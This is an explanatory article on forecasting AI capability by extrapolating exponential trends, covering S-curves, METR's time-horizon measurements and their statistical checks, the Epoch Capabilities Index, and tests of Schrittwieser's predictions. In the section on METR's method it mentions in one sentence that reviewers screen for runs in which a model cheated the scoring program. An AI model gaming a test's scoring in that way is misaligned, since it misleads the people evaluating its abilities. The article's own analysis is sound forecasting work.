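# Extrapolating exponential technological growth to judge future AI capability

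## Exponential growth, S-curves and what it means to extrapolate

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a quantity by extending the pattern of its past values. In artificial intelligence (AI), forecasters apply it to the computing power used to train models, the models' scores on standard tests, and the length of the tasks the models can complete. Several of these quantities have grown exponentially for years, so extending them even a short way gives very large numbers, and researchers disagree about how much to trust the result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes government officials, investors and the heads of AI laboratories as all having to anticipate where the technology is going. Extrapolated trends are among the main evidence available to them.

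### Exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by a constant factor in each equal period. The factor can be small. A savings account at 2% annual interest grows exponentially, and so does a bacterial culture that doubles every half hour. They differ in their doubling time, which is about 35 years for the account. The formula for exponential growth is y(t) = y0 · e^(kt), where y0 is the starting value and k is the growth rate. The doubling time is ln 2 / k, or roughly 0.69 / k.

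Suppose something starts at 1 and doubles every year. After ten years it reaches 1,024, and after twenty, a little over a million. On an ordinary chart, growth looks flat for more than a decade, and the last two or three years take up most of the height. A logarithmic scale spaces equal ratios equally, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Charts of AI progress often use this scale, which is why people argue about whether "the line" will continue.

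Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and a small error in the line's slope causes a larger error the further the line is extended. A quantity that doubles every six months grows by a factor of 1,024 in five years. If the true doubling time is seven months, it grows by a factor of about 380.

### The S-curve

Nothing physical grows exponentially for ever. A population runs short of food, and an epidemic runs short of people to infect. The usual model of growth towards a limit is the logistic curve, the best-known S-curve:

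y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

Here L is the ceiling, k is the growth rate at the start, and t0 is the inflection point, when growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down. On a logistic curve this happens at exactly half the ceiling. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) gives the speed of growth as y′ = k · (1 − y/L) · y. While y is tiny compared with L, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As y approaches L, that term shrinks towards zero and growth slows towards zero with it.

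The exponential that matches the early part of the curve is L · e^(k(t − t0)). The ratio of the logistic curve to this exponential is exactly 1 − y/L, so the curve falls below the exponential by the same percentage as the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 1% of its ceiling it is 1% below, at 10% it is 10% below, and at the midpoint it is 50% below. A forecaster who wants to find the ceiling early must therefore detect a gap of a few per cent, which ordinary measurement error can easily hide.

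In an invented example, three quantities all began by doubling every year and stand at 100 today, but their ceilings differ a hundredfold.

| Ceiling | Share of ceiling reached today | Years until the inflection point | Value in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 3.2 | about 990 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 6.6 | about 9,100 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 10.0 | about 50,600 |
| none | – | never | 102,400 |

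These three histories never differ by more than about a tenth in the past, but ten years on, the largest is about fifty times the smallest. However, the third column shows that raising the ceiling tenfold postpones the bend by only 3.3 doubling times. Someone who is wrong about the ceiling by a factor of ten will therefore be badly wrong about the final level but only moderately wrong about the date of the bend.

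Three exact measurements would determine a logistic curve, but real measurements are noisy and nobody knows in advance that the process is logistic. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of S-curves that are purely exponential up to half their ceiling and bend only afterwards. For these curves, even infinitely many perfect early observations would leave the ceiling unknown. They argue that the adoption of new products may work like this, because the first buyers can differ from later ones, in which case early sales hold no information about how many people will eventually buy. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports that even when the logistic form is correct, the confidence region for the ceiling is extremely wide if the data cover only the early and middle parts of the curve.

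The mistakes also tend to run in one direction, with fitted S-curves levelling off too early and too low. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, a fitted S-curve will flatten as early and as low as the constraints of the fitting procedure allow. Sandberg and colleagues similarly find that early fits tend to place the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current value. They cite a peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 which forecast that Covid-19 infections would peak that October and total 14.12 million worldwide. When Sandberg and colleagues wrote, in September 2021, the count was already at least ten times higher. They suggest reading an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that resistance to growth is strong from the start.

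When someone fits an S-curve to a rising series and finds the bend happening about now, the fit is weak evidence of a bend. It also doesn't support the view that growth has no ceiling, because data that can't show where a ceiling is can't rule one out.

### What an extrapolation assumes

*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) describes extrapolation as finding the curve that best fits past data and then extending it. Success depends on choosing a suitable curve, and a good fit to past data is a poor basis for that choice. It is better to withhold some of the data and see which curve predicts them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared curves in this way on four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. But the withheld data also come from the past, so the test cannot rule out a bend in the curve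 that has not yet begun.

Extrapolating with any curve assumes that the variable will go on behaving as it has behaved, as Armstrong (2001) explains in *Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data*. Whatever produced the past pattern must keep working, with the same effect. To show what happens when nobody checks this assumption, Armstrong quotes Mark Twain, who calculated that the Lower Mississippi, having shortened itself by 242 miles in 176 years, would be a mile and three-quarters long in another 742 years. Twain's trend was linear. Armstrong regards exponential trends as risky over long horizons and recommends damping them, which means shrinking the projected growth more the further ahead the forecast goes.

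Some statisticians use the data to judge whether a trend will bend, but Armstrong thinks knowledge of the subject, and of what makes the series vary, is a better guide. An earlier paper, *Causal Forces* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1993), tested part of this idea on 126 yearly economic and demographic series. Armstrong and Collopy judged whether the known causes pushed each series up, down or towards some average. They then compared a standard method that extends the recent trend with a forecast of no change. In the 84 series where trend and causes agreed, extending the trend cut the error six years ahead to less than half that of the no-change forecast. In the 20 series where the trend ran against the causes, the no-change forecast did better, with a typical error of 11.9% against 19.9%. The study is no guide to decades of growth, because its horizons are short and it records little more than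 the direction in which the causes push. Still, it suggests that a trend deserves more trust when someone can say what is driving it and has reason to think the driver will last.

Knowing the causes of growth can sometimes show where it will slow, even when early data cannot. In an epidemic, let R0 be the number of people whom each infected person infects when nobody is immune. In a population that mixes at random, the spread starts to die out once a share of 1 − 1/R0 has caught the disease. If R0 is 3, that share is two thirds, and a forecaster can work it out while case numbers still look exponential. But Sandberg and colleagues point out that estimates of R0 for a new disease are very uncertain early on, when people need them most. Forecasting from causes moves the uncertainty into the model of the causes. How much that helps depends on the subject. *What Can Be Forecast?* contrasts tomorrow's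 sunrise, which anyone can forecast precisely, with exchange rates, which almost nobody can, and attributes the difference to how well people understand the contributing factors and how much unexplained variation is left.

A more general objection to extrapolation is that the past proves nothing about the future. This is the problem of induction, which goes back to the philosopher David Hume. In Henderson's reconstruction of the argument in *The Problem of Induction*, any inference from observed cases to unobserved ones presupposes that the unobserved ones resemble them. We cannot establish this resemblance by logic alone, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. We cannot establish it from experience either, because an appeal to experience already assumes it.

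Someone who rejects a forecast of continued growth because of Hume's argument about induction must also reject a forecast of a plateau, since both assume that the future will resemble the past. "Every exponential so far has levelled off, so this one will" is an inference from past cases, and even an appeal to physical limits assumes that the laws of physics will stay the same. The two sides can usefully argue about whether to rely on the history of this trend or the history of other trends that once looked like it, and about how much anyone knows about the mechanism behind it.

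### The quantities that AI forecasters extend

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI models. Most benchmarks report the percentage of correct answers, so scores must flatten as they approach 100%, regardless of how the models' abilities are changing. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge on which the best scores rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% by 2024, with human experts at around 90%. A chart of those scores would soon look like the top of an S-curve because of the test's ceiling. Measures with no built-in maximum are attractive partly because they avoid this problem. One such measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

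Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. Sarma and colleagues estimate that it has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year for leading models since 2010, doubling about every five to six months. Developers decide how much compute to buy, so this trend depends on budgets, chips and electricity as well as on science.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, training data and training compute. It is usually a power law, in which each doubling of compute cuts the error by about the same fraction. If that fraction were 4%, ten doublings would cut the error by about a third. Using a scaling law to forecast the error in a given year also requires an assumption about how fast compute will grow. If compute stopped growing exponentially, the error would fall more slowly over time even if the law still held.

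Scaling laws are themselves trends, fitted across amounts of compute instead of across years, and they do not explain what causes AI to improve. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog post in defence of extrapolation, acknowledges that forecasters understand some of the factors behind AI progress better than others. They know how data centres work and what it costs to build them, but they are less sure how long researchers will keep finding new ways around shortages of training data. They do not know why scaling laws hold or whether they might stop holding. Nobody can therefore calculate the ceiling for AI as an epidemiologist might for a disease, though some of the inputs can be analysed that way.

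### Three positions

Sarma and colleagues separate two questions that people often treat as one: whether the current trajectory will continue, and whether it leads to the right destination. The three main positions on extrapolating AI progress differ in how they answer these questions.

- The trend will probably continue: every exponential ends eventually, but that fact gives no date, and there is no good reason to expect the end at the moment when someone happens to be making a forecast.
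- The curve will flatten: growth this fast uses up money, chips, power and data that cannot keep multiplying, or current methods will reach limits that more compute cannot overcome.
- The line does not show what people want to know: it may well go on rising, but the tasks behind it differ so much from ordinary work that it is a poor guide to what AI can do in practice.

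## The most-used measure of AI progress: how long a task AI can complete

Debates about whether the trend in AI progress will continue usually centre on a chart that plots the time horizons of leading AI models against their release dates. METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, first published it in March 2025. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that the *New York Times* has compared the chart to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and that the chart has also encouraged campaigns to slow AI down. Unlike a transistor count, which is a direct measurement, a time horizon is a statistical estimate that depends on which tasks METR chose, how long people took to do them, and what curve METR fitted to the results.

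### How METR builds the trend

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks. The easiest take a person seconds, and looking up a fact might take a few minutes. One of the harder tasks is to speed up a Python program by moving its work to a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about eight hours, according to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's original paper. The tasks are verifiable, meaning a program can check the results automatically.

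METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary mean. Because the people are new to the task, METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks had no usable times, for instance because too few people succeeded, so METR used an expert's estimate for those.

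Next, each AI model attempts every task several times, usually six or eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated the scoring program. METR then fits a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Fitting finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β describes how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. Some tasks are near-variants of each other, so METR groups the tasks into 79 families and gives each task in a large family less weight.

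Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any other success rate:

t = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β). Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, roughly right for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The predicted success rate is then 93% on ten-minute tasks, 82% on one-hour tasks, 50% on twelve-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon.

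This logistic curve describes how one model's success varies with task length. It has nothing to do with whether progress over time follows an S-curve.

The last step is to plot each model's 50% horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale and fit a straight line through the models that set a new record. The slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the method does not force the points onto a line. In March 2025 METR also tried a linear trend and a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date, and found that an exponential fitted much better than either. METR doesn't fit an S-curve because it has seen no slowdown.

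A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works on them. AI models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon can have much better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A long task must also be a connected whole, so METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

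### The results from March 2025 to November 2026

The March 2025 paper used 170 tasks and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They rose from about two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to about an hour for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nearly eleven doublings in six years.

There were already hints of a faster pace. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at around 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the set of tasks, correcting 53, removing 15 and adding 73 for a total of 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31. The table gives the doubling time under the old and new tasks for different starting points of the fitted trend.

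| Trend fitted to models released from | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures in the first row agree partly because METR reused its old values for models from before 2023 instead of rerunning them. In the other rows, the new tasks shorten the doubling time by about a fifth. Two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower on the new tasks, while GPT-5 scored 55% higher. Lower early points and higher late ones make the line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulties, so the two versions measure slightly different things.

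The estimated doubling time depends more on the starting date than on the tasks, which is one reason people quote such different figures for the same chart. For example, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the original plot's doubling time as four months. The March 2025 figure was seven months, and four is close to the January 2026 figure for models since 2023.

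Within weeks of the January update, METR was running short of hard tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra also reports that the model solved, at least some of the time, 14 of 19 software tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, METR has little data for estimating the task length at which its success rate drops to one half. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

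The next update, on 20 November 2026, added tasks that take people far longer than those in the original set. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In the same update, models did less well on work that requires judgment.

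A doubling time of 3.6 months means roughly tenfold growth a year. An earlier LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, derived the same rate from the January figures and put growth before 2024 at about threefold a year. The November doubling time, about 110 days, is within METR's January confidence interval for models since 2023 (107 to 161 days) but clearly shorter than the interval for the whole period since 2019 on the original tasks (162 to 223 days).

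### Which figures are comparable

Estimates of task length are comparable only when they come from the same set of tasks. The 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and the 27 hours in the November update come from different sets, so their ratio does not measure how much AI improved between February and November. The January revision changed estimates for individual models by between −57% and +55%, mostly because of the change of tasks and random variation between runs.

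Comparing models on the same set of tasks is safer. On the 228 tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had a horizon of 320 minutes. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. Both horizon estimates have wide error margins.

Doubling times vary less from one set of tasks to another than the time horizons themselves do. If a new set of tasks doubled every model's measured horizon, the doubling time would stay the same. The table above shows that, in practice, doubling times are only approximately the same across task sets.

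### How much the doubling time matters

The long-run and recent doubling times lead to very different forecasts. Starting from 27 hours and looking two years ahead:

- At a doubling time of 7 months, there are 3.4 more doublings and the horizon reaches about 290 hours, or seven working weeks.
- At 3.6 months, there are 6.7 more doublings and it reaches about 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work.

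Both forecasts assume steady exponential growth from the same starting point, yet they differ by a factor of more than nine. If the starting value were wrong by a factor of two, each forecast would be off by only that factor. The main concern in extrapolating this trend is therefore the growth rate, particularly whether the recent or long-run pace is the better guide.

### Statistical checks on the estimates

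METR found a mistake in its own fitting procedure, which until March 2026 included a penalty on steep curves that made every fitted curve a little too shallow. Correcting this lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In a research note for METR that month, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, Alexander Barry asked how much other reasonable modelling choices would change the results.

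One weakness is the logistic curve, which predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. Real models occasionally fail at trivial tasks, and fitting those failures makes the whole curve shallower. For a strong model, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Barry showed this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

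Errors in the task lengths are another weakness. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. METR is more likely to have overestimated the tasks with the longest recorded lengths, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To estimate the size of this bias, Barry added extra random error to the task lengths, measured how far the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero error. Because this method goes beyond the data, Barry warns against taking the result too literally.

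| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon of recent models | Effect on the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the logistic curve with a reasonable alternative | up to 35% lower | up to 100% higher |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, usually within 10% for others | lower for most recent models |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower | smaller change |
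| Correct for errors in task lengths | about 30% lower, but anywhere from 0 to 60% | about 20% higher, but anywhere from 0 to 50% |

Barry attributes the 40% drop in the second row to the large effect that a few tasks can have on a model's horizon. Most of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning problems about optimisation, which this model is especially good at. A drop like this could also mean that the model had seen the answers in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised these problems. According to the note, the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty overall, often a factor of two in either direction, and METR's published confidence intervals already include it.

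Most of these changes lower the latest horizons and barely change older ones, so they would also flatten the trend. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a horizon of about 3.5 minutes on the 228 tasks. Going from there to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 takes 7.7 doublings, or roughly one every 4.6 months. If the true figure for Claude Opus 4.6 were 40% lower, the doubling time would be about 5.0 months. With the largest correction, 60%, it would be about 5.5 months, which is still faster than the earlier pace of one doubling every seven months.

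A later reanalysis reached a similar conclusion. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), published on LessWrong on 29 November, instead estimated how uncertainty in those times affects the horizons and the doubling time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

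The two results are compatible, because an error that multiplies every task length by the same factor shifts the trend line without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, an error of that size would change the date at which the trend reaches a given horizon by a little over four months.

ErnestScribbler also found a correction in the opposite direction to most of Barry's. METR averages only the successful human attempts, so a task that half the people failed can look as short as one that everybody finished. Accounting for the failures raises horizons by 28–47%. Another possible bias, untested for lack of data, is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If so, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, the newest models' horizons would be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the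 published one.

### Whether equal steps on the chart are equal steps in ability

On METR's chart, the distance from 3 to 30 minutes is the same as the distance from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the two steps are equally hard for AI. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve, which can be steep in some places and flat in others, to the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks.

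The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A typical half-hour task is therefore hardly more difficult for an AI model than a typical two-minute one, and difficulty rises much less from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

To check that the flexible curve was not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curve on four, and predicted the results on the fifth. They repeated this for each group and scored the predictions in twelve ways. Both versions of their method beat METR's best method on all twelve. Much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly GPT-4's generation. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same, so the new curve changes the estimates for 2023 and 2024 more than those for 2026.

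Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's general ability on these tasks without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, those ability scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). The straight line on METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability than of task length. This matters more for forecasts than for describing past progress, because the longest of the 228 tasks takes about 30 hours and nobody knows how difficulty rises beyond that. The horizon would jump with little improvement in the models if 300-hour tasks turned out to be only slightly harder for AI than 30-hour ones, but it could stall while the models kept improving if they were far harder.

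### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the evidence of acceleration

The main alternative to the time horizon is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It combines many benchmarks into one score using item-response theory, a statistical method used in many school and university tests. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, based on which models do well on which benchmarks. This puts a model tested only on newer, harder benchmarks on the same scale as one tested only on older ones, provided enough other models were tested on some of each.

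The index draws on a much wider range of tests than METR's chart, but its units have no everyday meaning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150, and readers can't tell from those scores what GPT-5 can do that the older model can't. A time horizon is easier to interpret, though it depends on one collection of tasks and the human completion times assigned to them.

The index was one of four measures in Epoch AI's April 2026 study of whether progress has accelerated. The others were the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the early data for each measure and tested how well each curve predicted the following six months. It then added one data point and repeated the test, continuing until the data ran out.

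A pair of straight lines was the best predictor on every measure except WeirdML. One line is for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and the other is for all other models. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. For METR's measure, this means the doubling time shortened once, around the end of 2024, and then stayed the same.

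However, several curves that keep speeding up predicted almost as well. They imply superexponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps getting shorter. This differs little from exponential growth in the existing data, but the gap becomes large in a forecast. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the first doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 5% less time than the one before. The 27-hour horizon would then reach about 6,500 hours in two years, instead of 2,700 with a constant doubling time. The formula gives infinity at six years, so it can't be extended that far.

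WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. The benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. Only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, which also makes a change of pace hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and Epoch AI cautions that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

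A more recent claim of acceleration also uses the Epoch index. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises a METR study of Anthropic, which found that the company's progress on the index since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check this finding. METR's time horizons do not clearly show the same acceleration. The November doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is, if anything, slightly longer than the 89 days METR calculated in January for models since 2024. However, the two figures come from different tasks, and the time-horizon trend covers every leading developer, not just Anthropic.

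## The case for expecting the trend to continue

People who expect AI progress to keep its pace usually accept that all exponential growth eventually ends. They argue that there is no good evidence that the end is near, and that observers tend to dismiss fast growth while the numbers are still small.

### Schrittwieser's comparison with Covid-19

Julian Schrittwieser makes a widely read version of this argument in *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, an essay he published on his website in September 2025. Schrittwieser is a researcher at Anthropic who earlier worked on the game-playing systems AlphaGo Zero and MuZero at Google DeepMind, according to *Are We Misreading the AI Exponential?*, a podcast interview about the essay. He therefore has first-hand knowledge of the technology, and his employer benefits when people expect rapid progress.

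Schrittwieser compares the public discussion of AI in 2025 with the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, when politicians and journalists treated a global outbreak as a remote possibility even though the growth in cases already pointed to one. He thinks commentators repeat the mistake when they see a model make programming errors and conclude that AI will never program well, or when they notice little difference between two successive models and conclude that progress has stopped.

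The blog post *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* credits a similar comparison to the philosopher Will MacAskill, and mentions news reports that it was too soon for alarm because the virus had infected only 300 people outside China. At 300 cases, in a world of nearly eight billion people, the virus was about 25 doublings away from infecting everyone, so the low count was almost useless for predicting how far it would spread.

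The comparison is weaker on how long growth will last. Epidemiologists knew how the virus spread and how many people there were, but nobody knows how many doublings AI has left. The same blog post concedes that the case for continued exponential growth is less robust for AI than it was for Covid-19. It adds that progress could slow a great deal and still be fast. By its figures, the number of AI models that developers can run grows 25-fold a year. At a fifth of that exponential growth rate, the number would still nearly double every year.

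### The data and the three predictions

Schrittwieser used data from METR's time horizons and from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark with tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks from their own work. Expert graders compare a model's result with a professional's without knowing which is which. When Schrittwieser wrote, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons.

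Only the time horizons had grown exponentially. OpenAI describes progress on GDPval as roughly linear, and GDPval scores are percentages, which can't keep doubling. But GDPval added evidence that the improvement extended well beyond software.

From these data Schrittwieser made three predictions:

- By the middle of 2026, models will be able to work on their own for a full working day of eight hours.
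- Before the end of 2026, at least one model will match human experts across many industries.
- By the end of 2027, models will frequently outperform experts on many tasks.

The first prediction required growth only a little faster than the long-run pace of one doubling every seven months. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, so reaching eight hours by the end of June 2026 meant doubling about every six months.

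### How the predictions have turned out

On METR's measure, the first prediction came true about four months early, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. The confidence interval for that estimate starts at 5.3 hours, so this model alone does not establish that the prediction came true, but METR's November figure of up to 27 hours for public models leaves little doubt that it did.

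Schrittwieser correctly predicted where the METR measure would go, but the measure may not show whether models can work for a full day in the ordinary sense. Opus 4.6 solved most of METR's 19 software tasks of more than eight hours at least once, but Cotra notes that it solved only four of them reliably. Its horizon at an 80% success rate was little more than an hour. METR also warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work, because the test tasks are cleaner than most jobs and need less background knowledge. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

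In January 2026, the long-run pace implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours. After the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra called that forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. The November figure was 27 hours, far closer to the January forecast, which stayed near the trend, than to the revision made after one surprising model. The comparison is rough because the November figure comes from new and harder tasks.

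The second prediction has come true on GDPval, the benchmark that inspired it. In OpenAI's updated results, the best model wins or ties in roughly 74% of comparisons. The usual 50% threshold is generous because it counts ties, so a model could reach it while losing more often than it wins. But at 74%, the professional wins 26% of the time, so the model wins more often than it loses unless nearly half of the comparisons are ties. According to an October 2026 EconoTimes article, OpenAI did not report a GDPval result for its later model GPT-6 Astra.

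Other results are less favourable. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduces a benchmark covering eleven fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design, on which the best model scores 12%. The benchmark was designed to challenge the strongest models, and human experts might also score low, so the result does not show that models are worse than experts. METR's November tests compared models with people more directly. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The second prediction therefore holds for well-specified professional tasks, but it fails if "matching experts" includes deciding what work is worth doing.

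The third prediction is not due for another year. The GDPval results may already satisfy it, though, because Schrittwieser did not define "frequently" or say how many tasks count as "many".

These successes cover only about a year, and an S-curve that bends in 2028 would have produced them too. But they do count against people who said in 2025 that progress was already stalling. One of them complained in a LessWrong post, *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, that people were using straight lines on graphs to justify forecasts of very advanced AI before 2030. In 2026 the critic added "It looks like I was wrong!" to the post.

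### What someone who predicts a stop has to show

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued more generally in May 2026 that an S-curve in AI progress could level off below a worrying level of capability or far above it. People dismiss the idea that AI will reach such a level by saying that all exponentials eventually become S-curves. Alexander agrees that they do, but points out that this doesn't tell us when. He gives examples of forecasters who expected a trend to level off too soon, including the United Nations on falling birth rates, energy analysts on solar power, and a Wharton team that fitted an S-curve to METR's own data.

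Alexander thinks the best way to predict when the trend will end is to understand the process behind it. Someone who claims to understand it should have a model that includes the obvious inputs, such as data centre growth and the pace of algorithmic improvement, and should be able to say where existing models of AI progress go wrong. Someone who treats AI as a black box needs a default expectation, and Alexander proposes Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will last about as long again as it has lasted so far.

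METR's results fit several growth curves equally well, so the choice between them has to rest on something besides the fit. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, fitted four curves to the results, including one that levels off, and found no difference in how well they fitted. The curves that keep rising also give different dates for reaching a horizon of 125 years of human work. Steady exponential growth gave a 95% interval of June 2031 to October 2033, while a curve that speeds up gave July 2028 to March 2032.

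### Deriving Lindy's law

Alexander explains the rule with geysers. A visitor who knows nothing about geysers and passes one that last erupted 100,000 years ago should not expect it to erupt within the hour, because that would mean the visitor had arrived in the last tiny fraction of a very long cycle. If the geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

To turn this into a formula, suppose a trend lasts T years in total and someone looks at it at a random moment, when its age is a. Then a/T is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The trend lasts longer than t years in total only if a/T is smaller than a/t, and the probability of that is a/t. The chance that it lasts at least r more years is therefore

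P(remaining life > r) = a / (a + r)

This is a Pareto distribution with exponent 1. Alexander counts seven years of rapid progress, from 2019 to 2026. The chance that the trend lasts at least two more years is therefore 7/9, or 78%, and the chance that it ends sooner is 22%. The median remaining life is seven years, the value of r at which the formula equals one half.

The trend has a 50% chance of lasting another 2.3 to 21 years, and a 90% chance of lasting between about four months and 133 years more. Because these ranges are so wide, the forecast is mainly a reason not to be confident that the trend will end soon.

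The result also depends on whether "about as long again" refers to the average or the median. Alexander first states the law as an average, but with an exponent of 1, very long lifespans are so common that the average remaining life is infinite, and only the median is seven years. An average of seven years would require an exponent of 2. The chance of an end within two years would then be 1 − (7/9)², or 40%, and the median remaining life would fall to 2.9 years. Alexander says he doesn't know what assuming a Pareto distribution even means for AI.

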